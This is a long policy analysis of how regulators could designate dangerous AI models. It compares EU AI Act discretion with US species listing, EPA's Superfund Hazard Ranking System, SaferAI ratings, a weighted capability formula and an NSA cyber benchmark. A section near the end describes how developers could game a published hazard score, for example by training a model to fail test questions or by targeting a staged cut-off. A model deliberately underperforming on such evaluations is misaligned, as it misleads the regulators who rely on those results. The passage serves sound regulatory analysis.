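The lack of weights causes less trouble in the American rule than in Annex XIII, because each American factor is a possible cause of the same outcome. If officials find that a disease is driving a bat towards extinction, they don't need to weigh the disease against hunting. Annex XIII's criteria include parameters and training data, which every model has, so letting any one criterion suffice would cover every model unless the annex also set a level for each. It sets a level only for the number of business users. A rule closer to the American one would list specific dangers, such as substantial help with a cyberattack, and let the Commission designate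 a model if it found any of them.

The species law also requires the Service to decide solely on the best scientific and commercial data available. Officials therefore cannot delay a decision until the research is complete, or consider the economic cost of a listing. Article 51 refers to "appropriate technical tools" for judging capability, but neither it nor Article 52 has a comparable instruction for when the available tests are poor.

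*Taxa, Petitioning Agency, and Lawsuits Affect Time Spent Awaiting Listing under the US Endangered Species Act* (Puckett, Kesler and Greenwald, 2016) examined 1,338 species listed between 1974 and 2014 and found a median wait of 12.1 years for a process that is supposed to take about two. Vertebrates were generally listed faster than invertebrates and flowering plants, a preference that none of the Act's five listing factors explains.

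That figure is good evidence of how long a listing regime can take in practice. It is weaker evidence of how long the judgement itself takes, because the Service can find that a listing is warranted and still postpone it to deal with higher-priority species. The Commission would have far fewer candidates, but Article 52 gives it no deadline for deciding whether to designate a model, and even a tenth of the median wait for species would be more than 14 months. By then the developer might well have replaced the model. The compute presumption avoids this delay for the largest models, which is a good reason to keep it alongside the criteria.

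### The dispute over discretion

Supporters of official judgement argue that it lets officials adapt as the technology changes. A small model that is strong at coding, as OpenAI's o1-mini was, would probably fall below every compute threshold today. The Commission could designate it under the second route, whereas California's officials would have to wait for the legislature to change the law. A developer also couldn't be sure of avoiding designation by stopping its training run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

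The European Commission, which applies the rules, can also amend the threshold and Annex XIII by delegated act, a form of regulation that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It has raised the possibility of adding further thresholds as well as changing the present one.

The Commission has so far been slow to use this freedom. Bertuzzi (2026), a reporter for the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would pass the threshold in the following months. The threshold dated from 2023, and experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. If officials can change a threshold but don't, it will go out of date as fast as one fixed by statute, although leaving it alone does give companies a known number to plan around.

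Critics of discretion object that two officials may weigh the same facts differently, as with the two imaginary models above. A provider below the threshold then can't work out in advance whether its model will be designated. If the Commission designates it, the provider may suspect that the decision had more to do with the company than with the model, and it is hard to show otherwise when the criteria have no fixed weights. The provider can ask for a reassessment, but only six months or more after the designation.

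One reply is that compute will settle most cases, so officials will need to use judgement only in the few that a threshold handles badly. Another is that the scientific panel needs a majority to issue an alert, so a single expert with unusual views can't trigger one. This protection is limited, because the Commission can also act without the panel. EU law also generally requires the Commission to give reasons for its decisions, which would show a provider which facts led to the designation. The first provider would learn this only after its model had been designated, but later providers could learn from that case.

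None of these replies removes the objection, but its force depends on how often officials would disagree. Researchers have measured such disagreement among people who assess threatened species. The Commission could reduce it before the first real case by publishing decisions on a few imaginary models and by using its power over Annex XIII to specify how much autonomy or reach is enough. Fixing a weight for each criterion would make decisions even more predictable, but leave officials less room to respond to a model unlike those the weights were designed for.

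## Designation by score: how the US lists Superfund sites

EPA has used fixed weights since 1982 to decide which contaminated sites qualify for the National Priorities List (NPL), which makes them eligible for long-term cleanup under the Superfund law. Its scoring method, the Hazard Ranking System (HRS), gives each site between 0 and 100 points. A site that scores 28.50 or more is eligible for the NPL, according to EPA's *The Superfund Site Assessment Process* (2025).

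Congress passed the Superfund law in 1980, two years after the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, in New York State, caused a public outcry. The law required EPA to rank sites by relative danger but left the agency to work out how. EPA hired the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, to devise the Hazard Ranking System (HRS). At the time, scientists had models for some of the routes that pollution takes but no way to combine those models. *EPA's Priority Setting*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1994 review of methods for ranking waste sites, gives this history.

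Listing a site mainly leads to a detailed investigation, after which EPA decides whether to clean the site up. Listing does not by itself make anyone liable or require the owner to do anything, as EPA's *Regulatory Context of the HRS* explains. Owners still have reasons to fight a listing, since it can hurt a business's reputation, lower the property's value and make a cleanup more likely, as a federal appeals court noted in an opinion published by FindLaw.

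### Scoring one pathway

EPA scores four pathways by which contamination can reach people or wildlife: ground water, surface water, soil and subsurface intrusion, and air. Subsurface intrusion happens when contaminated vapour seeps from the ground into buildings. Appendix A to the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Oil and Hazardous Substances Pollution Contingency Plan* (2024) contains the rules. For a typical pathway, the scorer multiplies three numbers and scales the result:

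pathway score = (likelihood of release × waste characteristics × targets) ÷ 82,500

The divisor is set so that the score is 100 when the three numbers are 550, 100 and 150, which EPA treats as a reasonable worst case. Higher results are capped at 100. Scoring surface water and soil takes more steps because EPA scores several threats within each, such as drinking water and fish for surface water, and generally adds the scores together.

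A site scores 550 for likelihood of release if someone has observed the substance escaping or found it in samples. If the substance has a background level in the area, the sample must contain at least three times that level, and some of the contamination must come from the site. Without such proof, the scorer estimates the potential for a release from site conditions, such as how well the waste is contained, and can assign at most 500.

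For waste characteristics, the scorer picks the substance with the greatest potential hazard in that pathway and multiplies its toxicity, adjusted for properties such as how easily it moves through ground water, by a value for the quantity of waste. A table then converts the product into a much smaller number. A product of 1 million becomes 32 and one of 100 million becomes 100, so a hundredfold increase in the product only about triples the pathway score.

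Targets are the people, resources and sensitive environments that the contamination reaches or could reach. The person nearest the contamination adds 50 points if exposed at or above a health benchmark, such as a drinking-water limit, 45 if exposed below it, and at most 20 if the contamination has not yet reached them. Each person in the rest of the population adds 10 points if exposed at or above the benchmark and 1 if exposed below it. In the ground water pathway, a person the contamination has not reached adds at most a tenth of a point, depending on distance.

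Suppose arsenic from a disused factory has reached the ground water, and 22 people drink from wells where it exceeds the federal limit. The release is proven, so likelihood is 550. Arsenic has the highest toxicity value, 10,000, and the quantity value is 100, which gives a product of 1 million and a waste value of 32. The targets are 50 points for the nearest person and 220 for the population, or 270 in all:

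550 × 32 × 270 ÷ 82,500 = 57.6

If the other three pathways score zero, the site gets 28.8 and qualifies. With 21 people instead of 22, it would get 27.7 and fail to qualify.

Before anyone has sampled the ground water, the same site would score far lower, even if arsenic is already in the wells, because the scorer can't count it until a laboratory has found it. The likelihood would be at most 500, the nearest person would add at most 20 points, and the population would add about 2. The pathway would score around 4, and the site around 2.

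### Combining the four pathways

EPA combines the pathway scores by squaring each one, averaging the four squares and taking the square root. With G, W, S and A for ground water, surface water, soil and air:

site score = √[(G² + W² + S² + A²) ÷ 4]

If a site scores 57 for ground water and zero for the other three pathways, the sum of the squares is 3,249. A quarter of that is 812.25, and its square root is 28.5, exactly the cut-off. A plain average of the four scores would be 14.25, half the cut-off. EPA's *HRS Structure* gives four combinations of pathway scores that just qualify a site, shown here with their plain averages.

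| Pathway scores | Plain average | Site score |
|---|---|---|
| 57.00, 0, 0, 0 | 14.25 | 28.50 |
| 40.31, 40.31, 0, 0 | 20.16 | 28.50 |
| 32.91, 32.91, 32.91, 0 | 24.68 | 28.50 |
| 28.50, 28.50, 28.50, 28.50 | 28.50 | 28.50 |

Squaring the pathway scores gives the worst pathway more influence than a plain average would, but clean air still partly offsets poisoned water. A site with only one contaminated pathway can't score above 50, however bad the contamination, while a site that scores 51 on all four pathways gets 51 overall. On EPA's scoresheet for Lane Plating, a site in Dallas, the squared pathway scores add up to 10,000 and the site score is 50.00, the same result that a single pathway at the maximum would produce. EPA could use only the highest of the four scores if it thought the worst pathway alone should decide.

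The formula also affects where staff look for evidence. A site that scores 50 on one pathway and zero on the others needs only 7 more points on that pathway to qualify, or about 27 on a second one. Staff therefore have reason to concentrate on the worst pathway. If that pathway scores below 28.5, they can stop, because the site score can't be higher than the highest pathway score.

### From first report to final listing

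EPA often learns of a site from residents, state agencies or tribes, and anyone can petition the agency to investigate, according to EPA's *Hazard Ranking System (HRS)*. The first step is a preliminary assessment, in which investigators gather existing records on how the site's operators handled their waste, which substances might be there and who lives nearby. They rarely take samples at this stage.

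Staff can calculate an early score from these records. The National Academies describe a simplified method that fills gaps in the records with pessimistic values, so the early score should be at least as high as the full one. EPA can then drop a site with a low early score with little risk of missing one that would have qualified.

Historically, about three in five sites have gone on to a site inspection, according to EPA's *Site Assessment Process*. Inspectors take a limited number of samples where they expect the worst conditions, for example at points where people might be exposed. They can return for a second round of sampling if they need more data to support listing the site.

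A contractor or state agency working under one of EPA's regional offices then usually prepares the full score. At this stage, gaps in the record generally count against listing. EPA tells its scorers that the score starts at zero and rises as they present evidence. The regulation has a few exceptions, such as assigning a default toxicity value of 100 instead of zero when no substance on a pathway has usable toxicity data.

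The scorer also writes a documentation record, which explains the basis for the score and cites a source for every statement of fact. EPA wants primary sources, so a scorer should cite the laboratory data or the field notebook and not just the inspection report that summarises them. The training course recommends keeping a running score to find the facts that matter most, including any that could bring the total below 28.50 if they were wrong.

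The regional office checks the package and sends it to headquarters, where staff review it for policy and quality. A contractor also checks the scoring. If the package passes, EPA proposes the site in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and the public has 60 days to comment. EPA answers the comments in a published document and recalculates the score. It can then list the site, withdraw the proposal, or propose the site again. Opponents of a listing have 90 days to go to court.

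EPA has listed, or proposed to list, only about 4 per cent of the sites that completed the assessment process. Since 1991 it has added an average of 17 sites a year.

A qualifying score is one of three routes onto the list (EPA, 2014). Each state can also nominate one site as its top priority, regardless of its score, and EPA can add a site in response to a health advisory from the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal public-health body. By 1992, about two-thirds of the states had used their nomination, while the health advisories had led to only five proposals.

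These routes help to correct false negatives. EPA also has some freedom to leave qualifying sites off the list, because a qualifying score makes a site eligible but does not require the agency to list it. By policy, for example, EPA leaves most radioactive contamination at facilities with a current federal nuclear licence to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Where 28.5 came from

The Superfund law required at least 400 sites on the list. By 1982 EPA had scored about 700, and it set the cut-off at 28.50 so that enough of them would qualify. The first list, published in 1983, had 406 sites, according to EPA's *CERCLA, the NCP, HRS and the NPL*.

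The cut-off score of 28.5 mostly reflects how long a list Congress wanted. If Congress had asked for 200 sites, EPA could have set the cut-off higher and left about half of the listed sites off, though they would have been just as contaminated. The National Academies conclude that the number had no apparent significance as an absolute level of risk, so a site that scores 27 isn't necessarily safe.

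That is a reasonable way to set a cut-off for directing limited staff and money to the worst sites. But the public may well read a listing as a finding that a site is dangerous, and feel reassured when a site isn't listed.

In 1986 Congress ordered EPA to revise the HRS so that it reflected relative risk as accurately as feasible. The revision was due in October 1988, and EPA finished it in December 1990. The new version added exposure through soil, long-term toxic effects other than cancer, and the potential for releases to the air. It also gave more weight to people the contamination had actually reached. The revision made it possible to list a site that harmed only wildlife, which under the original system could not score high enough even if it did major damage to a national park.

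EPA then had to decide whether to keep the cut-off. It rescored 110 test sites and found that the new scores tended to be somewhat lower, so fewer sites passed 28.5. The agency considered moving the cut-off to maintain either the number of listed sites or the level of risk. Most commenters on this question, including states and companies, favoured maintaining the level of risk.

EPA kept the cutoff at 28.5 anyway. It had looked at the risks at selected sites and saw too little reason to lower the cutoff, and a change could also have caused administrative and legal difficulties. Because the scoring had changed, it was now somewhat harder for a site to reach 28.5.

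EPA's *Addition of a Subsurface Intrusion Component to the Hazard Ranking System* sets out the latest major revision to the HRS, which took effect in 2017 and added a component for vapour seeping into buildings. The HRS had lacked one for its first 35 years.

### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council's committee examined the version of the HRS that EPA adopted in 1990. It found the model broadly consistent with accepted science for a scoring system of its kind and credited EPA with extensive peer review and field testing, but it also found serious weaknesses.

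Most seriously, the scores did not match more careful estimates of risk. Several studies compared HRS scores with formal risk assessments or the judgement of expert panels and found little correlation. The committee pointed out that the risk assessments were uncertain, and that one study considered only human health, while the HRS also covers the environment. Even so, it thought EPA was probably listing a significant number of sites that did not belong and missing a significant number that did. The studies predate the 1990 revision or coincide with it, so they are weaker evidence about the current formula, but they are still a good reason not to trust a score just because experts designed it.

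Some of the mismatch probably comes from how the HRS treats toxicity. The scorer uses one substance for each pathway, so a site with twenty poisons can get the same waste value as a site with one. The scale can also rank substances wrongly at high doses. The committee imagined one site exposing people to cyanide and another exposing them to cadmium, both at 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight a day. The HRS rates cadmium ten times as toxic, because that dose is 2,000 times the level considered safe over a lifetime for cadmium and 50 times the level for cyanide. But the cyanide dose is closer to lethal. It is 20 per cent of the amount that typically kills half of test animals, compared with 0.4 per cent for the cadmium dose. The committee accepted that few sites would produce doses this high.

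The score generally rises with the evidence, so people can influence it by choosing how much data to collect. A state that wants to keep a site off the list can limit its sampling, while a community that wants a listing can keep sampling until it finds enough contamination. The committee noted that rich communities can better afford this than poor ones. It presented this as a design weakness and did not measure how often it happened.

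The cut-off also distorts scores, because once a site has passed 28.5, the scorer has little reason to collect more data. A site listed with 29 might have scored 60 after a full investigation. The committee warned that this makes scores a poor guide to which listed sites are worse. EPA doesn't use them to decide which cleanups to fund first, because the early investigations don't show how far the contamination extends.

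The committee also objected to the precision of the cut-off, because no environmental model can reliably distinguish a site at 28.4 from one at 28.6. EPA headquarters reviewed every site that initially scored above 25, which helped catch major errors, but the committee considered that margin too narrow and wanted the agency to account for uncertainty formally.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had suggested a remedy in 1989. EPA would set two cut-offs, list every site above the higher one and drop every site below the lower one. An expert panel would examine the sites in between. If the cut-offs were 20 and 40, for example, the arsenic site would go to the panel whether 21 or 22 people used the wells. This would limit official judgement to the cases where a small error matters most. However, EPA would still treat sites just above and just below each cut-off differently.

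The 1990 revision made the HRS more complete but much harder to use. Engineering students had once learned it as a laboratory project, and environmental groups had taught residents to check the scores of their local sites. The committee said neither was still possible. It argued that a simple scoring system is useful because outsiders can follow it. If a score needs nearly as much data as a full risk assessment, the agency might as well do one.

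### A simpler score for chemicals

In 2012 EPA used a much simpler score to choose which chemicals to assess first under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. It scored each candidate from 1 to 3 on hazard, on exposure, and on how long the chemical lasts in the environment or how much it builds up in living things. EPA added the three scores and ranked totals of 7 to 9 as high. The resulting work plan listed 83 chemicals, and a 2014 update raised the number to 90.

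Because EPA added these points instead of multiplying them, a low value on one criterion reduced the total less. A chemical with 3 for hazard, 1 for exposure and 3 for persistence got 7 out of 9 and ranked as high. Multiplying the values would have given the same chemical 9 out of 27.

EPA set aside chemicals with too little hazard or exposure data to score, as candidates for further data collection. At a Superfund site, by contrast, missing data usually lowers the score, so a reader who sees only the total can't tell a clean site from a poorly studied one.

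The work plan set priorities for EPA's own staff and placed no restrictions on the chemicals. But when Congress amended the law in 2016, it required EPA to draw at least half of the chemicals undergoing risk evaluation from the 2014 list. Legislators may later give legal weight to a rough score that officials designed for internal planning.

### The case for scoring

Scoring makes officials record their reasons in a form that others can check. A Superfund scorer has to enter a value for every factor used and cite the evidence for it, so a reader who disagrees with the result can find the entry responsible and recalculate the total without it. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the European Commission can weigh seven criteria without saying how much each one counted.

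Scoring also makes sites comparable. The regulation applies the same toxicity table and the same points per person to a plating works in Texas and a mine in Montana. If one site is on the list and another isn't, their scoresheets will usually show why. Officials can still favour a company when they decide where to sample or which sites to investigate first, but they would have trouble giving arsenic a lower toxicity value at that company's site than at others.

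The weights are matters of judgement. An EPA working group set the weight of environmental harm relative to harm to human health by the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions in several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The National Research Council's committee could not tell how widely those weights were meant to represent public values, and it wanted states to be able to adjust them. But EPA had published the weights in a proposed rule and invited comments before applying them to any site. If the criteria have no set weights, an official can weigh them differently for each site, after learning who owns it.

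People who object to a listing also know what they have to disprove. The owner of the arsenic site could keep it off the list by showing that one of the 22 people doesn't drink from the wells. EPA reports that commenters frequently dispute proposals and submit detailed analyses of the supporting documents. By February 1991, the agency had proposed and then rejected 79 sites, usually because the revised score fell below 28.5 or the site came under a different waste law.

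## What a weighted score for AI models would measure, and how its arithmetic decides

None of the laws, bills and orders described so far designates an AI model by adding up weighted points, the way EPA does for contaminated sites. Two pieces of research come close. SaferAI, a research organisation, has used 65 weighted criteria to score AI developers' safety policies, though not their models. The EU study by Hobbhahn and colleagues uses a formula to turn a model's test results into one number with a cut-off, but that number measures general ability instead of hazard.

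### SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the frameworks of 12 developers. Its criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total score: risk identification, risk analysis, risk reduction, and governance. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was.

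A framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent on a criterion. It scores 0 if it doesn't mention the matter, 25 if it partially addresses it and 50 if it moderately addresses it. Where a developer could reach the same goal in different ways, the researchers sometimes took the highest score instead of averaging the scores for each way.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33 per cent and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, at 24 per cent. The median score was 18 per cent. A developer that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

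One researcher initially scored three of the dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The account of the method gives no figure for reviewer agreement, which would have been hard to calculate because only one person initially scored each criterion. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute them one by one.

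Because the study rates documents, a developer with careful practices and a brief policy can score below one that ignores its own detailed policy. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its evaluations, although it had promised in its framework to share the results. A developer also gets credit for setting a capability threshold, even if a dangerous model could fall below it. G42 scored above Google DeepMind, but a regulator can't tell from this whose models are more hazardous. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

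### A formula for general capability

Hobbhahn and colleagues tried out their method on 33 models and four public tests, which cover general knowledge, difficult science questions, difficult mathematics and coding. With each result expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × knowledge + 3.27 × science + 2.30 × mathematics + 1.98 × coding − 5.25

The multipliers differ mainly because results vary more on some tests than on others. After adjusting for this, the four tests count almost equally, at 23 to 26 per cent each. The researchers arbitrarily set the cut-off at the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 0.993. Nine of the 33 models scored at least that much. The next model, Mistral Large, scored 0.942 and would have reached the cut-off with about 1.6 percentage points more on the science test.

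To test whether measurement errors mattered, the researchers added random errors to every result, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. About 98 per cent of pairs of models kept their order, which suggests the ranking as a whole is fairly stable. But errors of this size can still change the outcome for a model near the cut-off. An error of 2.5 points on the science test alone would move Mistral Large above it.

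The study calls this a proof of concept, and a regulator could use newer tests and a stronger reference model. But none of its four tests measures whether a model can break into a network or help someone make a weapon.

### Criteria for a hazard score

**Dangerous capability.** *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) reviews tests for the four kinds of risk in the EU's code of practice: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A regulator could score each separately. Tests for cyberattacks are fairly mature, and Meta publishes a large set of them, but tests for manipulation are at an earlier stage. In one OpenAI test, an AI tries to persuade another AI to send it money, so the results may not reliably predict how people would respond. If the regulator weighted the four risks equally, a weak test could influence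 the total as much as a good one.

**Autonomy.** METR, which tests AI models, estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. A regulator could convert those hours into points. However, METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, so the points might not separate the most capable models.

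*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for scoring AI agents, instead rates autonomy from 1 to 5 by how closely people supervise the agent. At 1 a person approves every action, and at 5 nobody reviews individual actions. The same model could get a 1 at one company and a 5 at another, so this scale is better suited to designating uses than models.

**Strength of safeguards.** Testers can measure how often a model refuses harmful requests, or how often they can get past its protections. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, a test by the industry group MLCommons of how well models resist such requests. A pure hazard score would leave safeguards out.

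Röttger, Hovy and colleagues propose that larger providers report each model's reach, meaning how many people use it every month. They leave out people who only see a model's output, since counting them would include almost every internet user. They argue that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although milder harms, such as the spread of a model's political bias, are almost certainly happening already. If a regulator added points for reach to points for weapons capability, it would be deciding how many extra users count as much as a given amount of help with a pathogen.

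**Whether the developer can recall the model.** This is the easiest criterion to measure. A model could score 0 if only its developer can run it, 100 if the developer has published its files, and somewhere in between if poor security makes theft likely.

Whether a developer can recall a model also affects how much weight its safeguards deserve. Anyone who has a model's files can retrain it, often well enough to remove its safeguards, so a high safeguards score should count for little once the files are public. A simple sum would count that score the same whether or not the files are public.

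Vanschoren doubts that a single number can describe a model's risks and would classify models using both general capability and demonstrated harmful tendencies. Cheap tests would be run on all models, and more expensive ones only on models that exceeded a capability threshold or were meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis.

### Averages, root mean squares and maxima

Even if everyone accepted the criteria and the test results, which models were designated could depend on the rule for combining the results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a regulator scores models from 0 to 100 on each of the four dangerous capabilities. Model A gets 100 for cyberattacks and 0 for the other three. Model B gets 40 on all four.

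| Combining rule | Model A | Model B | Designated at a cut-off of 30 | Designated at a cut-off of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 25 | 40 | B | Neither |
| Root mean square | 50 | 40 | A and B | A |
| Maximum | 100 | 40 | A and B | A |
| Fourth root of the product | 0 | 40 | B | Neither |

EPA combines its four pathway scores using the root mean square, which for Model A is √[(100² + 0² + 0² + 0²) ÷ 4] = 50. A regulator that averages the scores and sets a cut-off of 30 designates only B, while one that uses the root mean square and sets a cut-off of 45 designates only A.

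The best rule depends on how the harm would happen. If Model A's skill at cyberattacks is enough to cause a disaster, the average is a bad choice, because it lets the model's lack of knowledge about pathogens offset that danger. The maximum avoids this, but it ignores breadth, so a model with 100 on all four capabilities would score the same as Model A.

Multiplication suits factors that must all be present for harm to occur. For instance, an attacker needs both a capable model and access to it. A regulator could therefore multiply capability by availability for each kind of danger and take the highest of the four results.

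The regulator has to choose a rule by judgement, because a score of 40 on a test isn't a 40 per cent chance of anything. The choice would be easier if the scores were probabilities. If 40 meant a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe, and the four chances were independent, Model B would have an 87 per cent chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.6⁴). None of the four rules gives a figure close to that.

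### Weights, missing data and overlapping tests

Changing a single weight can reverse the order of two models. Model B's four scores are all 40, so its weighted average is 40 whatever the weights. Model A's average is 25 when cyberattacks count for a quarter of the total, but it rises to 45, above Model B's, if the regulator raises that weight to 45 per cent.

Changing the weights can also reverse a ranking in SaferAI's real scores. Anthropic leads OpenAI largely because it scored 49 per cent on governance, compared with OpenAI's 35. If governance counted for 15 per cent of the total instead of 25, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead with about 33.0 per cent to Anthropic's 32.3.

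The regulator must also decide how to treat missing scores. Suppose nobody has tested Model B for manipulation. Its average is 30 if the regulator counts the missing score as 0, 40 if the regulator leaves it out, and 55 if the regulator assumes the worst. With a cut-off of 35, the model would escape designation only if the missing score counted as 0. Counting missing scores as 0 would also reward developers for skipping tests. Assuming the worst would encourage testing, but it could lead the regulator to designate harmless models from small developers that can't afford the tests.

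Hobbhahn and colleagues estimated a few missing results from the models' other scores. This works well for typical models, but it would tend to underestimate a model that is unusually good at a skill it wasn't tested on.

A test that goes wrong can be worse than a missing one, because its score looks like a real result. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came 31st of the 33 models in the study, far below DeepSeek-V3 from the same company, which came fifth. The researchers noted that R1 ranked so low because it kept reaching its output limit before it gave an answer. Their table also gives Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, a slightly higher mathematics score than OpenAI's o1-preview, which is almost certainly another error. A regulator would need to catch such mistakes before it published a designation.

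Overlapping tests can also change the result. Suppose the regulator adds a second cyberattack test that measures nearly the same skill as the first, and Model A gets 100 on both. Its average over five tests is now 40, the same as Model B's. A third such test, with the same score, would raise Model A's average to 50.

The regulator can avoid this by averaging the tests for each kind of danger before combining the dangers. SaferAI weights its four dimensions equally, so a dimension doesn't gain influence by having more criteria. Principal components analysis, which Hobbhahn and colleagues use to set their weights, doesn't solve the problem. If someone added several similar mathematics tests, their scores would tend to vary together, and the formula would give mathematics more weight.

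In the study, dropping any one of the four tests left about 96 per cent of pairs of models in the same order, and dropping two left 90 to 94 per cent. But all four tests measure broad ability, so the ranking might be much less stable with tests for dangers that have little in common.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that combines a rating of a harm's likelihood with a rating of its severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables and found that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

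Suppose a regulator divides likelihood into three equal bands, numbered 1 to 3, does the same for damage up to $3 billion, and multiplies the two numbers. A model with a 34 per cent chance of causing $1.1 billion in damage is in the middle band for both, so it scores 2 × 2 = 4. A model with a 32 per cent chance of causing $2.9 billion in damage scores 1 × 3 = 3. The second model has the lower score, but its expected damage is $928 million, about two and a half times the first model's $374 million.

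Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when the more likely harms are less severe. That pattern seems plausible for AI, since people will presumably use models for small frauds far more often than for attacks on power grids. Cox also warned that different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways.

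Adding or averaging ratings can mislead, partly because ratings often show only an order. On such an ordinal scale, 3 is worse than 2 and 2 is worse than 1, but the two steps may not be equal. A sum or average treats the distances between the numbers as meaningful.

On SaferAI's scale, the points assigned to each label can change which framework ranks higher, even if the labels stay in the same order. A framework that partially addresses one criterion, for 25 points, and gets 75 on another averages 50, the same as a framework that moderately addresses both. If "partially addressed" were worth 35 points, the first framework would average more than the second, and if it were worth 20, the first would average less.

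*CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI systems in use, similarly assigns numbers to the EU AI Act's legal categories: 1.0 for high-risk systems, 0.75 for limited-risk systems and 0.6 for minimal-risk systems. The Act ranks these categories but doesn't set the risk of a minimal-risk system at six-tenths that of a high-risk one.

Test results have a similar problem, although they look more like real measurements. A model that improves from 80 to 90 per cent on a cyberattack test may have learned to solve the few tasks that matter most, while an improvement from 20 to 30 per cent may make no difference to an attacker.

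### Replies to Cox

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's work and argues for replacing ordinal ratings with real quantities and probability distributions. This would be the best solution if anyone could supply the numbers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers risk estimates still too unreliable to decide cases. It recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, and using a judgement about acceptable risk to help set them. A regulator could set a score's cut-off in the same way, by asking which abilities would make the risk too high. The cut-off would then have some connection to danger, which EPA's cut-off of 28.5 does not.

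Some scholars also think the usual rule against arithmetic on ordinal scales is too strict. Larroulet Philippi's *On Measurement Scales* argues that the standard division between scales with known and unknown spacing is too coarse, because researchers may know something about the spacing without knowing it exactly. A regulator in that position could recalculate the scores with several plausible spacings and designate a model only if it passed the cut-off under most of them. This wouldn't settle every case, but it would show which designations depended on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

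Multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for comparing options on several criteria, addresses the arithmetic problem more completely. Analysts ask decision-makers how much each step on a scale matters. For example, they might ask whether going from 0 to 40 on the cyberattack scale is as bad as going from 40 to 80. They then adjust the points until equal steps are equally bad.

Setting the weights means comparing a move from the bottom to the top of one scale with the same move on another, so each weight depends on what the top of its scale means. Cyberattacks should get a lower weight if the top score of 100 means "finds known software flaws" than if it means "can disable a power grid".

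Adding points across criteria is reasonable only if the importance of a one-step change in the score on one criterion doesn't depend on the scores on the others. Safeguards and recall don't meet this condition, so a regulator should combine them into a single criterion before adding up the points.

These methods make the panel state its values before it scores any models, as EPA did with its weights. They don't remove the subjectivity that Cox objected to, because two panels could still value the same step differently. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind them, but didn't call for a ban.

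### How developers could optimise against a published score

When a score has consequences, people have a reason to change the score without changing what it is supposed to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Since designation brings extra duties, most developers would probably want a low hazard score. A developer might lower both the score and the hazard by removing dangerous knowledge from its training data, or it might lower only the score by training the model to fail the questions on the test.

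Developers can use a published formula to see where a small change would lower their model's weighted score the most. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' version, losing 10 percentage points on the science test lowers the weighted score by 0.33, while the same drop on the coding test lowers it by 0.20.

To save money, the researchers also suggest giving models the tests in stages. In their example, a model that scores below 65 per cent on the knowledge test would not have to take the others. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came seventh of the 33 models overall but scored only 68.4 per cent on that test. A developer with a similar model could avoid designation by lowering its score on that test by 3.5 points.

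A developer can also get a low result without changing the model, by giving it poor instructions or too few tools. The study proposes standard test procedures and a ban on training models on the test questions. If the regulator gets a higher result with the same methods, the regulator's result would count instead. The researchers also point out that a low score would hurt a developer's reputation. That argument is reasonable for tests of mathematics or coding, which developers use to advertise their models, but weaker for tests of dangerous abilities, because few customers choose a model for its knowledge of pathogens.

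Other kinds of score have similar problems. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. If a regulator gave points for written safety commitments, developers could improve their scores by promising more. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public ratings may encourage promises made mainly for reputation.

Keeping some of the test questions secret, as MLCommons does with AILuminate, would make it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them. But the developer also couldn't calculate its score before the regulator does, and outsiders couldn't fully check the result.

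## Designation by confidential federal benchmark: Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) designates AI models using a classified test and a classified threshold. The NSA is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps secure the government's most sensitive networks. Its designation process is much more secretive than that of MLCommons, which keeps some of its test questions secret. Officials also wrote unclassified rules for working with developers but decided not to publish them.

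### What Section 3 requires

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave officials 60 days for two tasks. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, shared responsibility for both. The first was to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The second was to design a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine their models.

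The order doesn't define advanced cyber capabilities. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, gives the example of finding or exploiting software flaws at scale. Unlike a compute threshold, a test of such abilities can catch a small model that is good at hacking. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below its threshold.

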